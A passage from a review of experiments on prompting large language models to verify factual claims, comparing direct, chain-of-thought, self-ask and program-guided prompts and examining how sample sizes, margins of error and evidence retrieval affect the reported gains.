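Much of the same team then tested Arabic claims and reached a more favourable conclusion. Gupta, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Verify Arabic Claims?*, used 771 claims, again without evidence:

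| Model | Direct prompt | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40.2 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 30.6 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.9 | 59.8 |

The gains of 19 and 21 points are less impressive than they would be on a balanced test, because 730 of the 771 claims are false. A program that answered "false" every time would score 94.7, while the best result was 86.6, for Llama 3 8B with a two-stage prompt that first had it work through the Arabic claim in English. Any prompt that makes a model more inclined to say "false" will therefore raise its accuracy, whether or not the model has become better at telling true claims from false ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the imbalance doesn't compromise their assessment, but it leaves only 41 true claims that could reveal a model that rejects too many. They also report the gains as relative increases, so Llama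 3 70B's 21 points appear as 52 per cent.

### Gains that an average may hide

Supporters can reasonably reply that an average over many tasks, or over all the claims in a dataset, mixes easy cases with hard ones. If chain-of-thought helps only with claims that need three or four facts, and most claims in the test need only one or two, the average gain will be close to zero even though the prompt is worth using on the hard claims.

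Some support for this reply comes from the sceptics' own data. On StrategyQA, chain-of-thought raised the average score of Sprague and colleagues' 14 models from 68.7 to 73.0, and the gain was statistically significant for ten of them. Weaker models gained the most, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two highest scorers with a direct prompt, did slightly worse with chain-of-thought. One of the larger gains, for Gemma 2 9B, may be partly due to formatting, because nearly 12 per cent of its direct answers were unreadable to the scoring software.

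The murder mysteries in the MuSR dataset are a better example. Each is a story in ordinary prose, and the murderer is the suspect who had a motive, the means and an opportunity, so identifying the murderer is much like verifying a claim with three parts that must all be true. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 87.6 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 70.4 to 85.2 per cent. Sprague and colleagues class these stories as partly symbolic because of the rule behind them, but by that standard many multi-hop claims are partly symbolic too.

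Research from 2026 also gives the reply some support. In Greenblatt's tests without written reasoning, accuracy fell with each extra hop. Written steps therefore have far more room to help at four hops than at two, at least for a model working from memory. In the HoVer tests by Bu and colleagues, ProgramFC's lead over a direct prompt was also widest on four-hop claims, although the direct prompt was a very weak baseline.

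Claims can also be hard for reasons other than the number of facts. Abductive claims were the hardest in the tests by Dougrez-Lewis and colleagues, with an average error rate two to three times that on deductive claims. On CLIMATE-FEVER, chain-of-thought also did the most harm on abductive claims. The instruction to think step by step raised the error rate on them from 40 to 57 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet, from 21 to 58 for GPT-4 and from 33 to 56 for GPT-4o.

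## What the direct comparisons on the same claims found, and how much their samples can show

Supporters and sceptics mostly cite experiments that used different claims and models. Two papers from 2023 are more useful for ranking the prompts, because each tested a direct prompt, chain-of-thought, self-ask and a program-guided method on the same claims. Pan and colleagues' paper introduced ProgramFC, and Wang and Shu's introduced FOLK. The two papers rank the prompts differently, and many of the gaps between prompts are small enough to be due to chance.

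### ProgramFC's closed-book test

Pan and colleagues tested four prompts on InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2022. They also gave the whole claim to Codex and to FLAN-T5, the two models that make up ProgramFC. The scores are macro-F1. The last two columns give the plain average over the four sets and how far it is from the average for InstructGPT's direct prompt.

| Method | HoVer, two hops (1,126 claims) | HoVer, three hops (1,835) | HoVer, four hops (1,039) | FEVEROUS (2,962) | Average | Change |
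|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 56.51 | 51.75 | 49.68 | 60.13 | 54.5 | – |
| Chain-of-thought, worked examples | 57.20 | 53.66 | 51.83 | 61.05 | 55.9 | +1.4 |
| Chain-of-thought, instruction only | 50.30 | 52.30 | 51.58 | 54.78 | 52.2 | −2.3 |
| Self-ask | 51.54 | 51.47 | 52.45 | 56.82 | 53.1 | −1.4 |
| ProgramFC | 54.27 | 54.18 | 52.88 | 59.66 | 55.2 | +0.7 |
| Codex alone | 55.57 | 53.42 | 45.59 | 57.85 | 53.1 | −1.4 |
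| FLAN-T5 alone | 48.27 | 52.11 | 51.13 | 55.16 | 51.7 | −2.9 |

Chain-of-thought with worked examples beat the direct prompt on all four sets, by 0.7 to 2.2 points. Pan and colleagues report the gain as "2.7 points", but that figure is a relative percentage increase.

The instruction to think step by step, self-ask and ProgramFC all did worse than the direct prompt on the easier claims and better on the hardest. The step-by-step instruction lost 6.2 points on two-hop claims and 5.4 on FEVEROUS, but gained 1.9 on four-hop claims. Self-ask lost 5.0 and 3.3 points and gained 2.8. ProgramFC had smaller losses, of 2.2 and 0.5 points, and gained 3.2. Supporters of these methods would predict this pattern, since intermediate steps should help most on long chains. But on four-hop claims the direct prompt scored 49.7 and ProgramFC, the best method, scored 52.9, while guessing gets about 50. InstructGPT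 seems to have known too little about these claims for any prompt to help much.

The wording of the prompts may also have affected the result. The printed instruction-only prompt includes an instruction to think step by step but ends with "The answer is:", so the model may give a verdict straight away. Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer only after the model had written its reasoning. The poor score for the instruction may therefore be weak evidence of how well reasoning without examples works.

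The worked examples have a flaw too. One concerns the claim that the woman credited with the story of *Girl Crazy* is older than the director Ted Kotcheff. The chain-of-thought version says that Hampton Del Ruth wrote the story and was born in 1879, and that Kotcheff was born in 1931. It then concludes that the claim is false, even though those dates make Del Ruth older. The label is probably right because Del Ruth was a man, but the example never mentions this. The self-ask version states that Del Ruth is not older.

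Wang and Shu use the same example, one of only four in their chain-of-thought prompt. Their self-ask and FOLK prompts also include an example that uses facts about the Welsh singer Tom Jones to reject a claim about the American lyricist of the same name. Nobody has measured how much these mistakes affect the results, but they make it harder to treat either paper as a test of the prompts at their best.

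### FOLK's test

Wang and Shu ran every method with a later version of GPT-3.5. Chain-of-thought, self-ask and FOLK all received answers from a Google search, while the direct prompt had no search results. For ProgramFC, they ran the original code with a single program per claim and let it search Wikipedia. They left it out of the SciFact-Open test because it can search only a fixed collection. These are the macro-F1 scores:

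| Method | HoVer, two hops | HoVer, three hops | HoVer, four hops | FEVEROUS, numerical | FEVEROUS, multi-hop | FEVEROUS, text and table | SciFact-Open | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 57.1 | 45.0 | 55.9 | 48.5 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 49.7 | 52.2 | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 54.0 | 46.6 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 54.9 | +2.7 |
| Self-ask | 54.2 | 48.9 | 51.8 | 55.3 | 61.2 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 55.2 | +3.0 |
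| ProgramFC | 71.0 | 51.0 | 52.9 | 54.8 | 59.8 | 51.7 | – | 56.9 (six tests) | +4.3 (same six) |
| FOLK | 66.3 | 54.8 | 60.4 | 59.5 | 67.0 | 63.4 | 67.6 | 62.7 | +10.5 |

Chain-of-thought's average gain of 2.7 points over the direct prompt comes from two of the seven tests. It gained 10.7 points on the multi-hop FEVEROUS claims and 13.7 on SciFact-Open. Over the other five tests, it averaged 1.1 points below the direct prompt. It lost 7.9 points on four-hop HoVer claims, where its supporters expect it to help most, and 3.1 on two-hop claims. Self-ask scored higher than chain-of-thought in five of the seven tests, but one large loss on claims about text and tables reduced its average lead to 0.3 points.

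FOLK beat the direct prompt in all seven tests. Its smallest lead was a little over 4 points and its largest nearly 18.

The papers disagree about whether chain-of-thought beats self-ask. With worked examples, chain-of-thought scored 2.9 points higher than self-ask in Pan and colleagues' test and 0.3 points lower in Wang and Shu's. The papers also differ on how much ProgramFC gains over a direct prompt. They used different models, examples and evidence, among other differences. Pan and colleagues used 6,962 claims, while Wang and Shu drew 100 "from each dataset", with balanced labels. That probably means 100 for each of the seven tests, but it could mean 100 for each of the three collections, which would make the tests even smaller.

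### The margin of error on 100 claims

Another draw of 100 claims would contain more easy ones, or fewer, and the score would move.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual way to estimate how far accuracy on a sample may be from the true accuracy. The standard error of an accuracy *a* on *n* claims is √(*a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *n*), and the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 times that. For an accuracy of 60 per cent on 100 claims, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or 4.9 points, so the margin is about 10 points either way.

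| Claims in the test | Margin at 60 per cent accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 500 | ±4.3 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many claims. Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, recommends printing the standard error in brackets under each score, as other sciences do. Neither of the 2023 papers does this, which is typical. Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16 per cent of which reported any statistics.

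*New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy, and the margin of error depends on which one a reader wants to know. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions like them, and its margin is wider because it also accounts for the choice of questions. NIST found pairs of models that differed reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A fact-checker choosing a prompt needs to know generalized accuracy, because the claims they will check won't be the ones in HoVer.

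The formula works for accuracy, which is a simple average over claims. Macro-F1 is not, so researchers usually estimate its margin by bootstrapping. They redraw the test sample thousands of times, with some claims repeated and others missing, and see how much the score varies. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages but allows it for more complicated scores. Arawjo, who simulated small tests, warns against it for fewer than 100 items because the intervals are often wrong. When the labels are balanced and a model uses both about equally, accuracy and macro-F1 are close, so the accuracy formula is a fair guide to the margins in these papers.

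### Comparing two prompts on the same claims

Scores of 58 and 66 on the same 100 claims each have a margin of error of about 10 points, so their ranges overlap. That overlap doesn't settle whether the gap is real, because an unusually hard sample of claims would have lowered both scores. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the two prompts claim by claim.

The standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's, which dates from 1947. It ignores every claim that both prompts got right or both got wrong, since those can't show which is better. Suppose the results for a direct prompt and chain-of-thought look like this:

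| | Chain-of-thought right | Chain-of-thought wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct prompt right** | 46 | 12 |
| **Direct prompt wrong** | 20 | 22 |

Chain-of-thought got 20 claims right that the direct prompt got wrong, and 12 wrong that the direct prompt got right, so accuracy on the 100 claims rose from 58 to 66 per cent. If the prompts were equally good, each of the 32 claims they disagree on would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12, in either direction, would occur about 22 per cent of the time (a p-value of roughly 0.2). Researchers usually want a p-value under 0.05 before they call a difference statistically significant, so this eight-point gain does not meet that threshold. With 32 disagreements, the split would have to reach 23 to 9, a gain of 14 points.

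If chain-of thought corrected the verdicts on 200 claims in a larger sample of 1,000 and made 120 others wrong, the proportions and the eight-point gain would be the same, but the p-value would be below 0.0001.

Running this test on a published result requires each method's verdict on every claim, but papers normally print only the totals. Readers can still estimate the margin by assuming how often the methods disagree. For small gaps, the 95 per cent margin on the difference between two methods is about 1.96 × √(*d* ÷ *n*), where *d* is the share of claims that one method gets right and the other gets wrong, and *n* is the number of claims. If two methods were each 60 per cent accurate and made unrelated mistakes, *d* would be 48 per cent. Methods that share a model, and often the same evidence, will make more of the same mistakes, so 30 per cent is a reasonable guess.

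On that guess, the margin in each of Wang and Shu's tests is nearly 11 points, and only three of FOLK's seven leads over the direct prompt are larger than that. Averaging over about 700 claims reduces the margin to about 4 points. FOLK's average leads of 10.5 points over the direct prompt and 7.5 over self-ask are well above that, so chance is unlikely to explain either. Its 5-point lead over ProgramFC is borderline. The gains of 2.7 points for chain-of-thought and 3.0 for self-ask could be due to chance.

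In Pan and colleagues' larger test, the margins of error run from about 2 points on FEVEROUS to a little over 3 on four-hop claims. No gain over the direct prompt on a single set exceeds its margin. Among the InstructGPT prompts, the only losses that exceed their margins are those of the bare instruction and self-ask, both on two-hop claims and on FEVEROUS. Averaged over all four sets, chain-of-thought's 1.4-point gain is about as large as its margin, and ProgramFC's 0.7-point gain is about half its margin. The table's clearest finding is therefore that two of the prompts made InstructGPT less accurate on easier claims, while the evidence that any of them made it more accurate is weak.

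### How many claims a fair test needs

A researcher can work out the necessary sample before running anything. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for paired right-or-wrong scores:

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) ÷ *g*²

Here *g* is the gain to be detected and *d* is again the share of claims on which the methods disagree, both written as fractions. The 7.85 comes from two conventions, a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that exists, which is the test's power. For a gain of 5 points and 30 per cent disagreement, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.30 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0025, or about 930 claims.

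| Gain to detect | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement | 40% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 150 claims | 230 | 310 |
| 5 points | 620 | 930 | 1,250 |
| 3 points | 1,740 | 2,610 | 3,480 |
| 1.4 points | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |

The last row shows the size of the chain-of-thought gain in Pan and colleagues' test. Checking that gain reliably would take about three times as many claims as HoVer's validation set contains. Detecting the 0.3-point gap between self-ask and chain-of-thought in Wang and Shu's table would take around 200,000 claims, more than FEVER contains.

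In Kotawala's example, it takes 1,028 questions to separate two models that score 65 and 60 per cent and whose right answers overlap moderately. Users of three common references and calculators can easily arrive at 515, about half the right number, by applying the adjustment for pairing to a figure meant for unpaired samples. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 questions, assuming among other things that scores vary less than right-or-wrong verdicts do, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000.

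Small tests can miss real differences, and Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that the differences such tests do find tend to be exaggerated and sometimes point the wrong way. If one prompt is truly 5 points better than another and the two disagree on 30 per cent of claims, a test on 100 claims has only about a 15 per cent chance of reaching statistical significance. Significance would require an observed gain of nearly 11 points, more than double the true gain. In about 18 per cent of such tests, the better prompt would score lower. If researchers publish only the successes, the literature fills up with gains of 10 points or more that shrink when someone repeats the test.

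Card and colleagues found that natural language processing experiments often use too few examples to reliably detect the improvements they report. One popular test had only 147 questions, so it could reliably detect only improvements of about 5 points or more, but papers claimed an average improvement of 1.7 points on it. They estimated that fewer than half of the published comparisons they studied had adequate statistical power.

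Even very large tests can fail to separate models with similar scores. Kotawala compared neighbouring pairs among the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the test to resolve, and that rose to six after an adjustment for questions on the same subject, which tend to be easy or hard for a model together.

HoVer has a similar problem because many of its longer claims are extended versions of two-hop ones. A checker that lacks a fact in the original claim is likely to fail on the longer versions too, so 4,000 such claims provide less information than 4,000 unrelated ones. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related items instead of single items, which made it three times as large on one reading test.

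### One method, two scores

ProgramFC shows how far a small sample can mislead. Pan and colleagues scored it at 60.6 on open-book three-hop claims, using one program per claim. Wang and Shu scored the same method in the same setting at 51.0. Two later teams also reran it with other models writing the programs. These are the open-book macro-F1 scores on HoVer:

| Test | Program writer | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
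|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Codex | 69.4 | 60.6 | 59.2 |
| Wang and Shu | GPT-3.5 | 71.0 | 51.0 | 52.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 70.5 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder | 69.8 | 60.3 | 56.4 |

The 9.6-point difference on three-hop claims could come from the model or the sample. Wang and Shu used a different model, GPT-3.5, to write the programs, and they tested on 100 claims where Pan and colleagues had used 1,835. The later results favour the sample as the explanation, because programs written by three different models scored within about a point of each other and only the test on 100 claims gave a very different score. The difference is also about the margin of error for 100 claims. GPT-3.5 may still have written worse programs, and the four-hop scores, which vary more, leave that possibility open.

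The other rows of Wang and Shu's results suggest that the three-hop claims were unusually hard. All five methods scored lower on them than on four-hop claims, the reverse of what one would expect. Even the direct prompt, which had no search results and no plan, scored 45.0 on three-hop claims and 55.9 on four-hop ones.

Wang and Shu infer that logical formulas suit complex claims better, because FOLK's score increased by 10.13 per cent from three hops to four and ProgramFC's by only 3.68 per cent. But the direct prompt's score increased by 24 per cent, so the same reasoning would rank it best on complex claims. A simpler explanation is that the two samples of 100 differed in difficulty.

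The unlucky sample of claims distorts the gaps between methods in the table less than it distorts their scores, because every method was tested on the same claims. But FOLK led ProgramFC by 3.8 points on three-hop claims, and on that test the gap would have to be nearly 11 points to rule out chance. Different methods also came out ahead in the two later reruns.

### Larger tests since 2023

Several later teams have used the full validation sets. *Trification* (2025), which proposes a planner that arranges checks in a tree, uses the same 4,000 HoVer claims and 2,962 FEVEROUS claims as Pan and colleagues did.

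The most useful of the larger tests for ranking prompts comes from Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *STRIVE*. Their main aim was to train a model on its own reasoning, but they first tried several prompts on the untrained model, Llama 3 8B. It had gold evidence for all 6,962 claims, so every prompt worked from the same documents. The scores are macro-F1:

| Prompt | HoVer, two hops | HoVer, three hops | HoVer, four hops | FEVEROUS, sentences only | Average |
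|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.1 | 55.1 | 53.5 | 78.2 | 60.5 |
| Direct, with labelled examples | 55.3 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 79.2 | 60.7 |
| Chain-of-thought, instruction only | 63.8 | 57.1 | 57.5 | 84.9 | 65.8 |
| Chain-of-thought, structured examples | 69.7 | 66.7 | 59.6 | 85.7 | 70.4 |

The bare instruction to think step by step raised the average by 5.3 points, which is far outside the margin of error with this many claims. The gains on two-hop claims (8.7 points) and FEVEROUS (6.7) are clear even when considered separately. The 4.0-point gain on four-hop claims is probably real, but the 2.0-point gain on three-hop claims could be chance. The same instruction had lowered InstructGPT's score by 2.3 points in the closed-book test. The prompt used by Gong and colleagues has the model write its reasoning and its answer on separate lines, in that order, so it doesn't have the "The answer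 is:" problem.

The structured examples combine elements of chain-of-thought and the question-based methods. Each one splits the claim into parts, identifies who or what each vague description refers to, cites the evidence it relies on, and ends each part with "Supported" or "Refuted". For a claim about the defending champion at the 2013 badminton world championships, the chain first uses the evidence to identify him as Lin Dan, then checks his nationality and home region.

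Gong and colleagues also rewrote these examples as ordinary prose. The prose version did slightly better on two-hop claims, but the structured version did clearly better on three-hop and four-hop ones. Both versions used the same model, evidence and example claims, and the results support the idea that structure matters more as the number of hops increases.

The direct prompt is a weak baseline here, though. Even with the right documents, Llama 3 8B scored only 55.1 on two-hop claims, not much better than guessing. FLAN-T5, an older model, scored 73.7 on the same claims when Pan and colleagues asked it for a verdict in one step. Structured chain-of-thought raised Llama's score to 69.7, still below FLAN-T5's. Some of the gain may come from fixing Llama's poor handling of the short-answer format. Eight of the ten structured examples were refuted claims and only two were supported, which could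 also have shifted the balance of its verdicts.

Sun and colleagues, Bu and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues each ran several methods on one model. This removes one of the differences that make the 2023 results hard to interpret, but they covered fewer of the prompts. None of these tests compares a direct prompt, chain-of-thought, self-ask and program-guided prompting with one model on thousands of claims.

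### A test that would settle the ranking

Such a test is now quite practical. One current model would do every job, from writing the questions and programs to judging each step, so that no method would benefit from a stronger planner. Every prompt would include the same documents and worked examples on the same claims, and the reasoning in those examples would be checked.

Comparing four prompts with one another means testing six pairs, and each test adds to the risk of finding a difference that is only due to chance. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by six, which raises the necessary sample by about half. If two prompts disagree on 30 per cent of claims, detecting a 3-point difference would then take about 4,000 claims, the size of HoVer's validation set. Arawjo considers this correction too strict when all the methods answer the same items, so 4,000 may be higher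 than necessary for unrelated claims. However, some of HoVer's claims are linked, which increases the number needed.

Testing whether programs or questions help most on long chains takes a larger sample, because the prompts must be compared separately at each number of hops. HoVer's 1,039 four-hop validation claims can reliably show only differences of about 6 points or more between prompts. Researchers could add four-hop claims from HoVer's training set, since prompting doesn't require training on it. But HoVer has been public since 2020, and a recent model may have learned some of its labels, so newly written claims would be safer. A separate set of real claims would show whether the prompts rank the same when the wording doesn't reveal the steps.

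Asking for several answers to each claim would also help, as long as the researchers average the scores instead of taking a vote. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Averaging reduces the noise from the model's varying answers but not the noise from the choice of questions, so it can't replace a larger sample. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because that can change the model's average score and increase the variation between questions.

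The researchers would also need to publish the verdict each prompt produced on every claim. Anyone could then run McNemar's test on any pair of prompts, for any number of hops, without guessing how often the two disagree. If the four prompts scored within 3 points of one another on such a test, a fact-checker could reasonably choose among them by price and by how easy their written steps are to check.

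## Whether the gain comes from the reasoning or from the evidence

A fair ranking also requires giving every prompt the same evidence, which some of the best-known comparisons don't do. In Wang and Shu's test, only the direct prompt had no search results, so FOLK's 10.5-point lead over it could come from the logic, the documents, or both.

Written reasoning steps can raise a model's verification score in two ways. They may help the model combine the facts it already has, or they may lead to searches that find better facts. If only the searches matter, a fact-checker could run them and include the results in a prompt that asks directly for a verdict.

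### Reasoning with and without a search

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) came close to separating the effect of reasoning from the effect of evidence. Its prompt has the model alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. One action fetches the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia page, or suggests similar names if the page doesn't exist. Another finds the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase.

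They then made simpler prompts by deleting parts of the same worked examples. Deleting the thoughts left a prompt for searching without written reasoning, deleting the actions and results left an ordinary chain of thought, and deleting everything left a direct prompt. These are the scores for PaLM, in per cent. The HotpotQA score counts only answers that match the correct one exactly.

| Prompt | FEVER, no search | FEVER, search | HotpotQA, no search | HotpotQA, search |
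|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 57.1 | 58.9 | 28.7 | 25.7 |
| Written reasoning | 56.3 | 60.9 | 29.4 | 27.4 |

On FEVER, reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.8 points when the model couldn't search and raised it by 2.0 points when it could. Searching raised accuracy by 1.8 points without reasoning and 4.6 points with it. So reasoning seems to have helped mainly with deciding what to look up and making sense of the results. These effects are small, though, and detecting a 2-point difference reliably would take nearly 6,000 claims if the two prompts gave different verdicts on 30 per cent of them.

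Searching lowered both HotpotQA scores. Yao and colleagues had deliberately made the search tool weak, to force the model to reason about what to fetch. They read 50 wrong answers from each of the two reasoning prompts. Without a search, 56 per cent of the errors came from invented facts or reasoning and 16 per cent from faulty reasoning. With a search, none came from invented facts or reasoning, but 47 per cent came from faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same steps, and 23 per cent from searches that found nothing useful.

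PaLM also gained nearly as much on FEVER without any documents. When Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains of thought per claim and took the most common verdict, accuracy rose to 60.4 per cent, half a point below the version that searched. The best FEVER score, 64.6 per cent, came from combining the two methods and searching only when fewer than half of the 21 chains agreed on a verdict. All of these scores are far below the 89.5 per cent reached by the best system trained on FEVER at the time.

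### Why questions and programs find better documents

When a claim leaves out a name, such as Christopher Nolan's in the Interstellar example, ProgramFC can find the name with one line of its program and search for it in a later line, which a search on the claim's words alone can't do.

Pan and colleagues measured how much this helped. Their baselines searched Wikipedia once per claim and kept the top ten paragraphs, while ProgramFC searched at every step, pooled the results and also kept ten. ProgramFC had higher recall at 10, the share of the gold paragraphs found among those ten, on every set of claims. The largest improvement was 37.1 per cent, on four-hop claims. This is probably a relative gain, like the other percentages in the paper.

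Better recall should make ProgramFC's lead larger in the open-book setting than with gold evidence, where there is nothing to find. These are its gains in macro-F1 over FLAN-T5 judging the whole claim, with a single program per claim:

| Claims | Gain with gold evidence | Gain open-book |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer, two hops | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| HoVer, three hops | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| HoVer, four hops | 7.6 | 3.7 |
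| FEVEROUS, sentences only | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The FEVEROUS claims fit the expectation, since about three of the four points that ProgramFC gained there seem to come from finding better documents. But on four-hop claims, half the gain disappeared with retrieved evidence, even though recall had improved most. This is probably because recall was still poor, as it was when BOOST reran ProgramFC.

Better searches also seem to explain gains on real claims. In *QuanTemp* (2024), which introduced a test set of numerical claims, splitting claims into questions improved the verdicts, especially on claims with conflicting evidence. The researchers attributed this to better retrieval for partly correct claims.

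Evidence can help so much that the model has little left to reason about. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports tests on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. Adding curated summaries of evidence raised macro-F1 by 24 points for GPT-4o mini with web search and by 16 points for GPT-4o with web search. Without the summaries, these two models linked to the exact PolitiFact article on the claim in 44 and 46 per cent of their answers, respectively. A model that finds the published fact-check can copy the verdict. HiSS filtered out such pages, but many open-book tests on real claims are exposed to this problem.

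### The same answers for every prompt

Wang and Shu ran an extra test to find out whether FOLK won because it asked better questions. They gave chain-of-thought and self-ask the search answers to FOLK's questions, so all three methods judged the HoVer claims from the same facts. These are the macro-F1 scores, with the change from each prompt's earlier score, when it used its own questions, in brackets:

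| Method | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought with FOLK's answers | 57.8 (+3.8) | 41.2 (−5.4) | 44.6 (−3.4) |
| Self-ask with FOLK's questions and answers | 62.0 (+7.8) | 43.3 (−5.6) | 42.9 (−8.9) |
| FOLK | 66.3 | 54.8 | 60.4 |

FOLK's questions helped the other prompts on two-hop claims and hurt them on longer ones. FOLK was still 16 to 17 points ahead on four-hop claims, so its lead there must come from the last stage, where the model checks each predicate against its answer before giving a verdict. This is the best evidence in the paper that the form of the reasoning matters.

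The test is small, however. If Wang and Shu used 100 HoVer claims for each number of hops, the four-hop gaps are too large to be chance. But if they used 100 in all, each number of hops had only about 33 claims, and a gap would have to reach almost 19 points to rule out chance, which neither four-hop gap does.

The low macro-F1 scores of 43 and 45 also suggest that GPT-3.5 gave one verdict far too often. Checking the predicates one by one may have helped mainly by correcting that bias.

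Another of Wang and Shu's tests shows how much depends on the search. Their HoVer scores for FOLK come from searches that Google restricted to Wikipedia, the source of the HoVer claims. When they let FOLK search the whole web, its scores fell to 62.6, 50.9 and 54.7 on two, three and four hops. The direct prompt, with no search at all, had scored 55.9 on the four-hop claims. Over the three sets, FOLK's average lead over the direct prompt shrank from 7.8 points to 3.4. The logic was the same in both versions, so the choice of source accounts for more than half of the lead on HoVer. (With about 300 claims, chance could explain part of that drop too.)

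The larger tests by Gong and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues gave every prompt the gold evidence. They offer stronger support for the view that written steps can help on their own, mostly when the model is weak or the chain is long.

### Rumours with evidence matched to each part

Even with gold evidence, a model that checks four parts of a claim can be shown all the documents each time, or only the sentences that bear on each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on 399 real rumours.

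The rumours are tweets about five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split them into 1,169 sub-claims, which the researchers checked by hand. Three PhD students then read news articles from within two days of each event, highlighted the sentences that bore on each sub-claim, and labelled it true, false or unverified. For a tweet about the Germanwings crash in the French Alps, the sub-claims and labels were:

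| Sub-claim | Label |
|---|---|
| A Lufthansa Germanwings Airbus jet has crashed | True |
| The jet was carrying 148 people | False (the evidence has 144 passengers and six crew) |
| The crash occurred in southern France | True |
| The jet was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf | True |

The tweet as a whole is labelled true because the number matters less than the rest. ProgramFC and FOLK would both reject it, since they require every part to be true. Labels on real rumours evidently don't follow that rule, so a checker has to decide which parts matter.

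Akhter and colleagues had Qwen3-14B judge each rumour in five ways. With "repeated" evidence, all the evidence for the rumour appears again after every sub-claim. With "matched" evidence, only the highlighted sentences appear after each one. Some versions of the prompt also included the students' label for each sub-claim. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false ones.

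| What the model received | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole claim with all its evidence | 56.4 | 60.7 |
| Sub-claims with repeated evidence | 58.1 | 62.6 |
| Sub-claims with repeated evidence and correct labels | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence | 54.9 | 62.2 |
| Sub-claims with matched evidence and correct labels | 62.7 | 65.6 |

Only the last version was clearly better than judging the claim as a whole. It raised macro-F1 by 6.3 points, and Qwen corrected about two verdicts for every correct one it made wrong. The 2.3-point gain with repeated evidence and correct labels could be due to chance.

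Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps only when each part has its own evidence and a reliable label. In the successful version, a person supplied the relevant sentences and the correct label for every sub-claim, so the model only had to weigh the parts. Matched evidence without the labels gave a macro-F1 1.5 points lower than not splitting the claim, but a balanced accuracy 1.5 points higher, so it's hard to say whether it helped. The 6.3-point gain is better read as an upper limit on what splitting could add here than as an estimate of what a working system would gain.

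They also replaced the students' labels with Qwen's own. Macro-F1 was 59.6 with matched evidence and fell to about 43 with repeated evidence. The paper's label percentages imply that this test had only 78 rumours, or about 55 without the unverified ones. That is enough to take the drop seriously, but not to tell whether 59.6 is better than the score from judging the claim whole.

The kind of labelling error also mattered. A small trained network labelled sub-claims less accurately than Qwen, with a macro-F1 of 45.8 against 56.9, but its labels, used with matched evidence, led to almost the same score on whole claims, 58.4. The network answered "unverified" on 35 per cent of sub-claims, compared with 16 per cent for Qwen, and an "unverified" label probably harms the final verdict less than a confident error does.

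The researchers then tried splitting on two other datasets, for which they had only repeated evidence and no labels. On 163 claims about the pandemic from COVID-Fact, macro-F1 fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance. On 1,181 claims on various subjects from MMM-Fact, it fell by 6.7 points, from 75.5 to 68.8. Splitting made about 20 correct MMM-Fact verdicts wrong for each wrong one it corrected.

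That loss may have more to do with the length of the prompt than with splitting the claim. Each MMM-Fact claim has six to ten sources, and the prompt repeated all of them after every sub-claim. The researchers cut off any prompt longer than 40,960 tokens, so the model may have missed evidence that it saw when it judged the whole claim.

These results are about splitting claims, not about chain-of-thought in general. Qwen3-14B is a reasoning model, and every prompt in the test asked it for an explanation, so the test did not compare reasoning with a direct prompt.

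### Why the 2024 studies disagreed

Three studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about splitting claims into parts, and Akhter and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the disagreement. The studies differ in where the evidence for each part came from.

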